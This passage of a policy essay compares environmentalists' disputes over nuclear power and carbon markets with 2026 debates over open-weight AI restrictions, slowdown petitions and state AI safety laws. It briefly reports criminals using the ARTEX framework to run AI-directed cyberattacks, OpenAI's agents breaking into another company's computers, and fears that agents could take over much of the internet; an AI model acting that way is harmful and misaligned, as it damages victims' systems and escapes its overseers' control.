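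By 20 November the government had not restricted Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the government was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for instance, runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped the rule would discourage companies from relying on Chinese AI without angering industry or Beijing. It would do little about hackers, who have no reason to comply.

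### Evidence from the autumn

Hackers had meanwhile begun to use AI on a larger scale. Much of the evidence concerns ARTEX, a program that directs AI models through the stages of a cyberattack. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, but criminals were using it by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Chinese models were the most common on attackers' copies of ARTEX, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their mix of ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards.

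This supports the fear that dangerous capabilities will spread, but does not prove that open weights were the cause. A cheap model with weak safeguards would attract criminals even if they could only rent access to it. ARTEX also works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and blamed illegal resellers of model access as well as cheap open models. The agency added that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

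ARTEX shows how hard it is to recall a published file. The developer took it down on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition continued to circulate. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI issued another warning on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world.

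### What would replace a restricted model

Coal or gas has often replaced lost nuclear power, but demand for AI is more flexible than demand for electricity, because a company can switch to a smaller model or do without AI. The replacement for a restricted model also depends on whose models a government restricts.

If the United States restricted its own developers, many users would probably turn to Chinese models. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were already Chinese. ORF Middle East argues that restrictions have shifted the lead in open-weight models to China without reducing attacks. Users switching to Chinese models would be the closest parallel to replacing nuclear power with coal, since the substitute could be more dangerous. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American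 models in its comparison.

If American companies were banned from using Chinese models, some would switch to American open models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and others would pay for closed ones. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much as the $0.28 it estimated for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, at $6.12 against $15.17 for its closed equivalent. At closed-model prices, some companies would use less AI. Criminals would keep using the Chinese models. A restriction would reduce misuse much more if developers everywhere withheld their most dangerous models, which would require China's agreement.

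### Who would gain

Just as fossil-fuel interests gained from opposition to nuclear power, closed AI companies could gain from restrictions on open models. Axios wrote that a ban on Chinese models could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI signed the letter against restrictions, and Amodei rejected a ban even though he acknowledged it would protect companies like his from competition.

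Companies on the other side have financial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and would lose potential sales in China under Amodei's first proposal. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that many customers use to run open models. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Kimi for some of its internal work. These interests are a good reason to check each company's claims, but almost every participant has one, so they are not a basis for deciding which theory of danger is right.

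### Whether anyone can measure the harm

Estimates of deaths from coal are uncertain, but nobody has even a rough equivalent for open-weight models. An estimate for cyberattacks would require the damage they caused, the share that used open models, and the share of those that would not have happened if the attackers had been limited to closed models. The FBI's findings help a little with the second number. The existence of illegal resellers suggests that the third could be well below 100%.

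The worst harms people fear from open models resemble a reactor accident more than coal smoke. Nobody has used an open-weight model to start a pandemic, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating that absence as evidence of safety. The benefits are uncertain too. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of advanced open models and had to infer it from research on open-source software. The harm from a few companies controlling AI is probably the hardest to measure, because it would consist largely of competition and scrutiny that never happened.

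### Where the comparison misleads

A nuclear regulator can order a reactor to close if inspectors find a fault. Closure does not remove the used fuel, but it ends the risk of a meltdown during operation. But when researchers find a dangerous ability in an open-weight model after its release, the developer can only warn people. The spread of weapons knowledge is the closer nuclear parallel, and governments have tried to prevent it because they cannot reverse it.

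Open-weight models also differ from reactors in scale. A new reactor supplies one region's grid, and other countries can decline to build their own. But people anywhere can download a published model, so a country that restricts open models remains exposed to those released elsewhere.

A company that regrets withholding its model's weights can publish them within a day, whereas a country that regrets cancelling a reactor may wait a decade or more for a new one. This favours caution about the most capable models, provided that other developers also hold back. But if Brookings is right about regulatory capture, the companies that benefit from a temporary restriction may gain enough influence to make it permanent. Delay also has limited value against hacking. On AISI's figures, withholding open models at the level of GLM-5.2 would have preserved a lead of months, which helps only if defenders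 use that time to repair their systems.

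## The dispute over carbon markets

Environmentalists disagree about which laws to demand as well as which technologies to accept. Carbon markets have been especially divisive because the groups that support them usually negotiate the terms with large polluters. Some environmentalists refuse to join these talks, and others reject the resulting deal. These disputes may not decide whether a law passes.

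### Two plants and a cap

Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a government wants to reduce the total from 200 tonnes to 140. It issues 140 permits, each good for one tonne, and gives 70 to each plant. Plant A can cut its emissions for $10 a tonne, but Plant B is harder to modify and would have to spend $50 a tonne.

If the plants cannot trade, each has to cut 30 tonnes. If they can, A cuts 60 tonnes and sells its 30 spare permits to B. Any price between $10 and $50 leaves both owners better off, and the table uses $30.

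| | Plant A | Plant B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions without trading (tonnes) | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Cost without trading | $300 | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| Emissions with trading (tonnes) | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Cost of cuts with trading | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| Payment for permits | receives $900 | pays $900 | $0 |
| Final position | gains $300 | pays $900 | costs $600 |

Emissions fall by the same amount for a third of the cost. The government does not need to know which plant can cut emissions cheaply, because each owner compares its own costs with the price of a permit. Owners make the same comparison under a carbon tax, but the tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity of emissions uncertain, the reverse of a permit market.

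### What critics object to

Many carbon markets let a company use offsets, which are credits for emissions cuts made outside the market. Instead of buying permits from plant A, plant B could pay a landowner not to fell a forest whose loss would release 30 tonnes. Plant A would then cut only 30 tonnes, and the two plants would emit 170 between them. The offset makes up for the extra 30 tonnes only if the landowner would have felled the trees without the payment. Otherwise, total emissions are 30 tonnes over the cap, so regulators have to judge what the landowner would have done.

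Critics separately object that free permits give polluters a valuable public asset for nothing. At $30 each, the 70 permits that each plant received are worth $2,100. Economists reply that giving permits away does not change which plant cuts emissions. If the government gave all 140 permits to plant B, A would still cut 60 tonnes and would buy the 40 permits it needed from B. But an auction would raise money for tax cuts, clean energy or help with fuel bills. Giving permits away gives up that revenue to win the companies' support.

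Environmental justice groups, which campaign against the concentration of pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods, object to the trade itself because Plant B emits as much after it as before the law. Carbon dioxide does not harm the people next door, but a plant that burns coal or oil also emits soot and other pollutants that do. A government could require plants in badly polluted areas to make their own cuts, but that would lose some of the savings. Each such change makes the law more attractive to some partners and less attractive to others.

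### The Environmental Defense Fund and acid rain

By the end of the Reagan administration, Congress had rejected 70 bills on acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide from power plants reacts in the air. Most environmentalists wanted to make utilities install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from exhaust gas. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade*, Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) instead proposed a market in emissions to C. Boyden Gray, White House counsel to the new president, George H. W. Bush. Gray had EDF's staff help draft the legislation.

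Environmental groups had largely rejected pollution trading since the economist John Dales proposed it in the 1960s, as E&E News' *The epic journey of a modest proposal* recounts. EDF's fellow members of the Clean Air Coalition tried to censure it. Krupp recalled that they objected both to the idea and to EDF talking to a Republican White House at all.

EDF was willing to bargain, but it refused to support a bill without a hard cap on total emissions, arguing that permits would be worthless unless they were scarce. The White House's first draft had limited only the rate at which the dirtiest plants could emit sulphur dioxide, not the total. Bush accepted the cap despite his chief of staff's objections and chose a cut of ten million tons a year, which environmentalists wanted, rather than the eight million his advisers recommended.

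*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell 36%, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal plants generated 25% more electricity. Emissions reached the long-term target of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million by 2010. Continuous monitoring and a $2,000 fine for every excess ton produced nearly complete compliance. Estimated savings relative to conventional regulation range from 15% to 90%, depending on the regulation used for comparison.

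Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emissions reductions to cheaper rail freight rather than to trading. After Congress deregulated freight rates, railways had begun charging much less to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. The largest benefits, which came from people breathing fewer fine particles, were also unintended. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected. Most estimates put the total annual benefits between $59 billion and $116 billion, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

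Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, tested whether trading had moved pollution to more harmful places. They estimated that in 2002 the market saved 761 generating units about $200 million compared with a uniform emissions standard. But plants in the thinly populated West had sold permits to plants in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the pollution. Health damage was $2.1 billion higher than if every plant in the programme had used only its own permits.

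Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting one figure from the other and calling the market a failure, because the savings cover only some of the plants and the two figures use different comparisons. The extra damage was 1.8% of the total, which is small compared with the benefits of the cap. They compared places by population, not income, so their result supports the general worry about where pollution goes but does not show that poor neighbourhoods did worse.

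The bargain had a weakness that few people noticed in 1990, which was that the law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no power to lower the cap when researchers learned how harmful fine particles were. The agency tried to tighten it through a separate rule, but a federal court struck that rule down in 2008, partly because it allowed unlimited trading between states. Permits that had cost more than $1,200 in 2005 sold for 56 cents in 2012. Stricter state limits took over much of the market's role in cutting emissions. Emissions from coal plants still rose by more than 18% in 2025, to 705,000 tons, according to E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*.

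Division among environmentalists did not prevent this law. The Clean Air Act amendments, which included the market among many other measures, passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21. The sponsors could have lost every legislator who shared the Clean Air Coalition's doubts and still passed the bill. EDF's critics may even have helped EDF, because the White House wanted environmentalists' approval and only EDF offered it on these terms, but the record does not show that Bush's advisers reasoned this way.

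### The alliance behind Waxman-Markey

EDF and its partners tried to repeat the success with carbon dioxide. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), launched in 2007, brought more than two dozen chief executives together with EDF, NRDC, The Nature Conservancy and a few other environmental organisations. Members paid $100,000 a year and spent two years negotiating a plan for a national carbon market. The Waxman-Markey bill in the House of Representatives drew heavily on that plan and set a target of cutting emissions by 17% from 2005 levels by 2020.

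The House passed the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 members vote to proceed, and sponsors tried repeated compromises without finding the votes. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, abandoned the effort in July 2010.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the campaigners had wrongly expected sympathetic companies to bring Republican senators with them, as had happened with acid rain, and had overlooked how far the party had moved against environmental laws. She also thought the alliance constrained environmental groups more than companies. A company could help write a favourable bill inside USCAP and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against it. EDF and NRDC had no such alternative,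 and the agreement might collapse if they demanded tougher terms, so they conceded more and more free permits and offsets.

Skocpol also complained that almost nobody outside Washington was ready to fight for the bill. She compared the bill with the health insurance law that Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, had spent two years and $47 million building a network that could lobby members of Congress in their own districts. The coalition wanted a government-run insurance plan, but when the Senate would not accept one, it kept pressing for the rest of the law.

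Climate campaigners probably spent more than the health coalition, but mostly on advertising. One campaign sent about 200 organisers to 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertisements promising "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". The advertisements seldom explained what the bill would do for a household. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and warned that it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year.

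Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and 350.org, which were to the left of USCAP, did not back the plan because they considered it too generous to business. In the spring of 2010, Senate negotiators tried to attract industry and wavering senators by offering to remove the EPA's authority to regulate greenhouse gases under existing law, a concession that resembles the preemption of state AI laws. The offer angered the Sierra Club, which had been close to supporting the bill. Skocpol criticised these groups too, for never asking whether they could have helped pass a basic law and strengthened it later.

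### Replies to Skocpol

Skocpol relied on a sympathetic book about USCAP by Eric Pooley, who then joined EDF. In Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*, Pooley replied that she was blaming the most effective part of the campaign. He argued that USCAP had ended corporate America's de facto veto over climate laws and was the main reason the bill passed the House. He said its members had always known they would also need popular support. They tried to recruit unions, churches and veterans but had little time, and many environmental groups with strong local networks stayed out because the bill did not excite them. Pooley called this a failure of execution rather than strategy.

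Pooley therefore partly blamed division among environmentalists, but he put more blame on the oil industry, conservative protesters and President Obama's decision to put health care first. Skocpol doubted that Obama could have changed the result. The White House had helped find the last votes in the House, and when campaigners asked for more help in the Senate, Obama's chief of staff told them "to get me some Republicans". She also rejected the recession as an explanation, since the House passed the climate bill and both chambers passed the health law during the same slump. Those votes show that the recession did not make a law impossible, though it may well have made warnings about energy bills more persuasive.

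Bill McKibben, the founder of 350.org, questioned whether passing a compromise bill would have achieved much. In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, he wrote that a partial reform had helped in health care, but that after so much delay a small price on carbon would no longer achieve what it might have achieved a decade or two earlier. On that view, groups that withheld support from a weak bill had not made a tactical mistake. Skocpol herself later acknowledged that organisations that preferred EPA regulation to a market with many free permits might prove right, at least for a time.

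### The missing Senate votes

The Senate's 60-vote requirement explains the defeat better than any quarrel among environmentalists. Earlier bills for a carbon market had won 43 votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008, when supporters thought six absent senators would have joined them. Mother Jones' *Obama and Climate Change* (2010) estimated that even a watered-down bill would win at most about 55 votes, and called that optimistic. Even if the Sierra Club and Greenpeace had endorsed the final compromise, its sponsors would still have needed at least five more senators. The most likely candidates were Republicans and coal-state Democrats, who had little to fear from either organisation.

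The same arithmetic weakens the comparison with health care. When health reformers first needed 60 Senate votes, Democrats and their allies held 60 seats, and a local network was well placed to keep those senators in line. Climate campaigners needed Republican votes as well as Democratic ones. Health reformers also finished their work under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. Some defenders of the climate campaign said Obama should have forced its use for climate legislation, but Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule that out.

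The effect of companies' lobbying is easier to estimate. The economist Ashwin Rode and a co-author used a prediction market in which people bet on whether the bill would become law. According to emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, they classed lobbying companies as expected winners if their share prices rose when the bill's odds improved, and as expected losers if their share prices fell. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports their calculation that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%.

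Expected winners from the bill spent more than expected losers, but the losers lobbied more effectively. This does not contradict Skocpol's statement that opponents had far more money overall, because she also counted advertising and ideological groups. Taken at face value, the estimate gives the bill a 58% chance of failure with lobbying and 45% without it, so lobbying would account for a little under a quarter of the risk. The estimate assumes the bettors judged the odds well, but a 55% chance of passing without lobbying seems generous for a bill that had perhaps 55 votes and needed 60.

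Skocpol could still be right about the longer term, since years of organising in Ohio or Indiana might have changed what their senators would support. But Pooley, who had visited several states at the time, wrote that many activists were already attempting this kind of work, with limited success because conditions were unfavourable.

### Washington State votes on a carbon price

Washington State offers a better test, because voters could approve a measure by simple majority and the advocates changed their coalition between attempts. Initiative 732, on the November 2016 ballot, would have created the first state carbon tax in the United States. The tax would have started at $15 a ton and soon risen to $25, with the revenue returned mainly through a cut in the state sales tax. Its designers hoped that a tax that did not enlarge the government would appeal to conservatives as well as environmentalists.

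They lost allies over that choice. Unions, environmental justice groups and some environmental organisations wanted the money spent on clean energy and the most polluted neighbourhoods, and several objected that the measure's designers had not consulted them. The Spokesman-Review's *Initiative 732* noted before the vote that the measure had not won over some groups that would normally support one like it. Follett (2016), in *Washington Carbon Tax Measure Goes Down In Flames*, an article for the conservative Daily Caller, listed 350.org, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club among the groups that did not endorse it, and reported that some environmentalists claimed credit for its defeat.

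Voters rejected the tax by 59.25% to 40.75%, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax (2016)*. Opposing companies had spent fairly little and the state's economy was growing, so neither money nor a recession explains the result well. Division among environmental groups could explain it, but about 287,000 people who voted no, roughly one in six, would have had to vote yes for the measure to pass. Endorsements from those groups would have had to be unusually persuasive to change that many votes, particularly among voters who simply disliked paying more for petrol.

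The groups that had withheld support in 2016 helped write the next measure, Initiative 1631. It proposed a fee of $15 a ton, rising each year, to fund clean energy, forests and affected communities. Environmental organisations, unions, tribal nations and groups representing people of colour campaigned for it together. It lost in November 2018 by 56.56% to 43.44%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Initiative 1631, Carbon fee*, with the more united coalition gaining less than three percentage points over the 2016 measure.

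Oil companies paid for most of the opposition campaign, which spent more than $30 million, about twice as much as supporters did. Unity may have helped a great deal but been offset by the advertising, or it may have helped little while a fee that funded new spending lost some of the voters whom the tax cut had attracted. It is impossible to tell which from the two results, because the coalition, the policy and the opponents' spending all changed at once. The results do rule out the simple lesson that advocates lost in 2016 because they were divided and would have won if united.

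### A cap that survived

In 2021 the state's Democratic legislature adopted a carbon market without asking the voters. The state auctions many of the permits, gives others to utilities and to industries that face outside competition, and directs at least 35% of the spending to heavily polluted or otherwise disadvantaged communities. The supporters had changed again, and they were less united than those behind the carbon fee that failed in 2018. BP, which had helped finance the campaign against the fee, backed the bill. Front and Centered, a coalition of environmental justice groups that had supported the fee, opposed the bill, partly because trading could leave pollution where it was.

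Opponents, who blamed the cap for high petrol prices, collected enough signatures to put a repeal, Initiative 2117, on the November 2024 ballot. Voters rejected it by about 62% to 38%.

| Year | Question put to voters | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Adopt a carbon tax and cut the sales tax | 40.75% | 59.25% |
| 2018 | Adopt a carbon fee and spend the proceeds | 43.44% | 56.56% |
| 2024 | Repeal the 2021 cap | about 38% | about 62% |

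Defenders of the cap had important advantages in 2024. They heavily outspent the repeal campaign, and the oil industry did not finance repeal as it had financed the opposition in 2018. Auctions had also raised more than $2 billion by then, which paid for buses, home improvements and other visible projects. A broad coalition defended the law, but it is hard to say how much its unity added to these advantages.

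The wording of the ballot may have mattered as much as any of them. In all three years a majority voted no, which left the law as it was. Voters who are unsure about a complicated measure often choose to keep the existing law. That tendency hurt advocates of a carbon price in 2016 and 2018 but helped them in 2024, because the legislature had already enacted one.

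## How AI safety groups disagree over regulation

Environmental groups divided over carbon markets partly because supporters of a market had to negotiate with polluters. AI safety groups face a stranger situation because frontier companies have fought some AI laws and endorsed others, and in 2026 several began asking governments to help them slow their own work. Some campaigners see this as their best opportunity yet, while others suspect the companies of choosing rules that suit them.

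### What each demand assumes

The broadest demand is for a halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the call, including five Nobel laureates. PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, want governments to enforce a halt by treaty. Their proposal assumes that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that inspectors could catch a country that cheated. Supporters of a treaty admit that it would delay useful inventions, give up the American lead and open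 some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think a race would be worse.

Employees of frontier companies asked for much less in "Pacing the Frontier", a petition they published on 28 July 2026. They requested American support for an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. The premise is that companies would slow down if they could trust their rivals to do the same. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes, everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company that slows alone risks losing to the others. A promise to slow down is therefore worth little unless someone can check it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause", according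 to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, proposes "Plan A", a slowdown agreed between the United States and China that falls between the petition and a ban. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s even under that plan, so a slowdown can still mean very rapid change.

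Encode and the Secure AI Project have concentrated on transparency laws. The reasoning behind these laws is that publicity will restrain companies, or at least that lawmakers need the information before they can do more. Mandatory testing goes further, because outsiders must recognise a dangerous model before it does harm. Anthropic has proposed rules of both kinds. According to The Decoder's summary, developers of the most capable models would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would keep companies from picking the most lenient evaluator.

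Liability laws allow victims or governments to sue after harm occurs. They work best when a court can trace the damage to a company that can afford to pay for it, so they offer little protection against a catastrophe. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already hold AI companies liable much more aggressively. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta points to liability as a reason to leave companies alone, arguing that it already gives each of them an incentive to train models safely at its own pace.

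The weakest measure is a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The controls are voluntary and described as "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Such commitments rely on companies to keep them even when doing so becomes expensive.

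### Three state bills

California's SB 1047 combined several of these demands. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 with the backing of Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued developers that failed to comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

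Advocates disagreed about how to respond to the veto of SB 1047. Some had considered the bill moderate, and decided that if companies would fight even this, the movement should stop making concessions and try to make a pause politically possible. Others wrote a narrower bill, Wiener's SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protected whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

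New York's bill, the RAISE Act, lost its strongest provisions after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million. New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later amends it, and Kathy Hochul negotiated such a deal with the sponsors that December. The deal removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

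| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care against disasters | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

Advocates may have won laws because they gave up audits and liability, but the evidence for this is the decisions of only two governors. Between the two California bills, Newsom also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which made it easier for him to sign SB 53. The earlier bill, SB 1047, may also have helped by making SB 53 look mild.

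Preemption threatens all of these laws. AI safety groups easily opposed the measure that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025, because it offered them nothing in return. The choice would be harder if Congress offered a national law with mandatory testing. Some groups might give up the state laws for it, while others would fear ending up with a weak national law and no state ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state rules on AI development. That September, OpenAI said it wanted mandatory national requirements and would keep supporting state bills. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still offering only "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", so advocates had not yet had to choose.

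### The companies' own employees

"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,324 signatories on 2 August, by Willison's count. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety. According to an early tally that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*.

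Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called the petition progress but objected to almost every sentence. He thought it should have said that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the field closely, also preferred Soares's sentence but pointed out that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. He thought the petition was deliberately and rightly ambiguous about which risks people feared, since this allowed them to sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. The petition is an incompletely theorised agreement, and Soares's complaint is essentially the 1967 warning in the Sierra Club's magazine that advocates should not begin with a compromise.

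### Amodei's plan

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that even a substantial slowdown was untenable. In September he changed his mind. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he did so because AI was increasingly building its successors, progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

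Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. The third step was agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought a ban on uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest to achieve, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself the hardest.

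Amodei wrote that the campaigners' pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two could now be very useful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turned the plan into five principles for legislation, including the speed limit. In it, he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

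Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown. Huang saw no need for any new laws.

### Partners or opponents

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that the industry should not design its own regulation. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the law requires those supervisors, and that banks listen to them because they face enormous fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and earns a fraction of an employee's pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that if Anthropic's funders match the pay instead, the evaluator will depend on them.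 Karpf compares this arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators but a weaker one to Amodei's whole plan, because the plan asks governments to make evaluators compulsory. Anthropic's proposal to assign evaluators to companies would also solve part of the problem. But it would not make evaluators well paid or easy to find, or address Karpf's underlying complaint, which is about who writes the rules.

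Critics inside AI safety make a similar case. Liron Shapira, a commentator who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, says the company makes it look acceptable for anybody to build AI. In the same debate Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said he thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem but would have preferred nobody to be moving towards superintelligence. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports their exchange alongside an attack from the other direction by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compared AI companies to oil companies in a 2024 survey of AI safety experts. If people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest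 oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong".

Karpf and Shapira argue that commercial pressure will eventually determine what a company does, whatever its founders want. Neither accuses Amodei of lying, so proof of his sincerity would not answer their argument. The best evidence against it would be a frontier company giving up something valuable when no law required it to. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Karpf answers that the company was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

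### Who negotiates, and who finds out when

The Sierra Club's board learned of the Diablo Canyon deal only weeks before the deadline, and members voted after the club had committed itself. The alliance behind Waxman-Markey was more formal, but it also negotiated in private. The groups outside it felt no obligation to support the result.

"Pacing the Frontier" was more open, since anyone could read the text before a government acted on it. However, employees had presented it as their own request, and the day after it appeared Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials. Soares guessed that every company's communications staff had fought over the wording. This doesn't make the request a bad one, but it does mean that the companies helped define the tools that would restrain their own work.

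No AI safety group traded its consent for anything, so the petition could not cause a quarrel like the Sierra Club's over whether to honour a promise. The groups were also not party to the White House accord of 29 September, which was between the president and the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

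Elected officials have a better claim to bargain for the public, but they too have appealed to the companies. On 3 September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws asked the laboratories to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for pacing their work. They explained that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, but added that the framework was not a replacement for legislation (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

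Of the AI organisations, METR is in the position most like that of the environmental groups inside the climate alliance. Amodei named it as a possible embedded evaluator. SE Gyges, a critic whom Karpf quotes, says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The environmental groups softened their demands because the alliance might otherwise have collapsed. An evaluator that could lose its access has a similar reason to be cautious, but METR would also lose its value to everyone if people stopped believing its reports.

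### Money for elections

The companies also oppose each other in election spending. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda", launched in August 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress.

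In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift was more than thirty times PauseAI's total resources since 2023, and groups that regard at least one frontier AI company as a partner can see it as a benefit of working with one. Groups that distrust all the companies may worry about which safeguards the candidates will favour. OpenAI now calls for mandatory safety rules, but its president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund a campaign against the author of one of the few such rules that exist.

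### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

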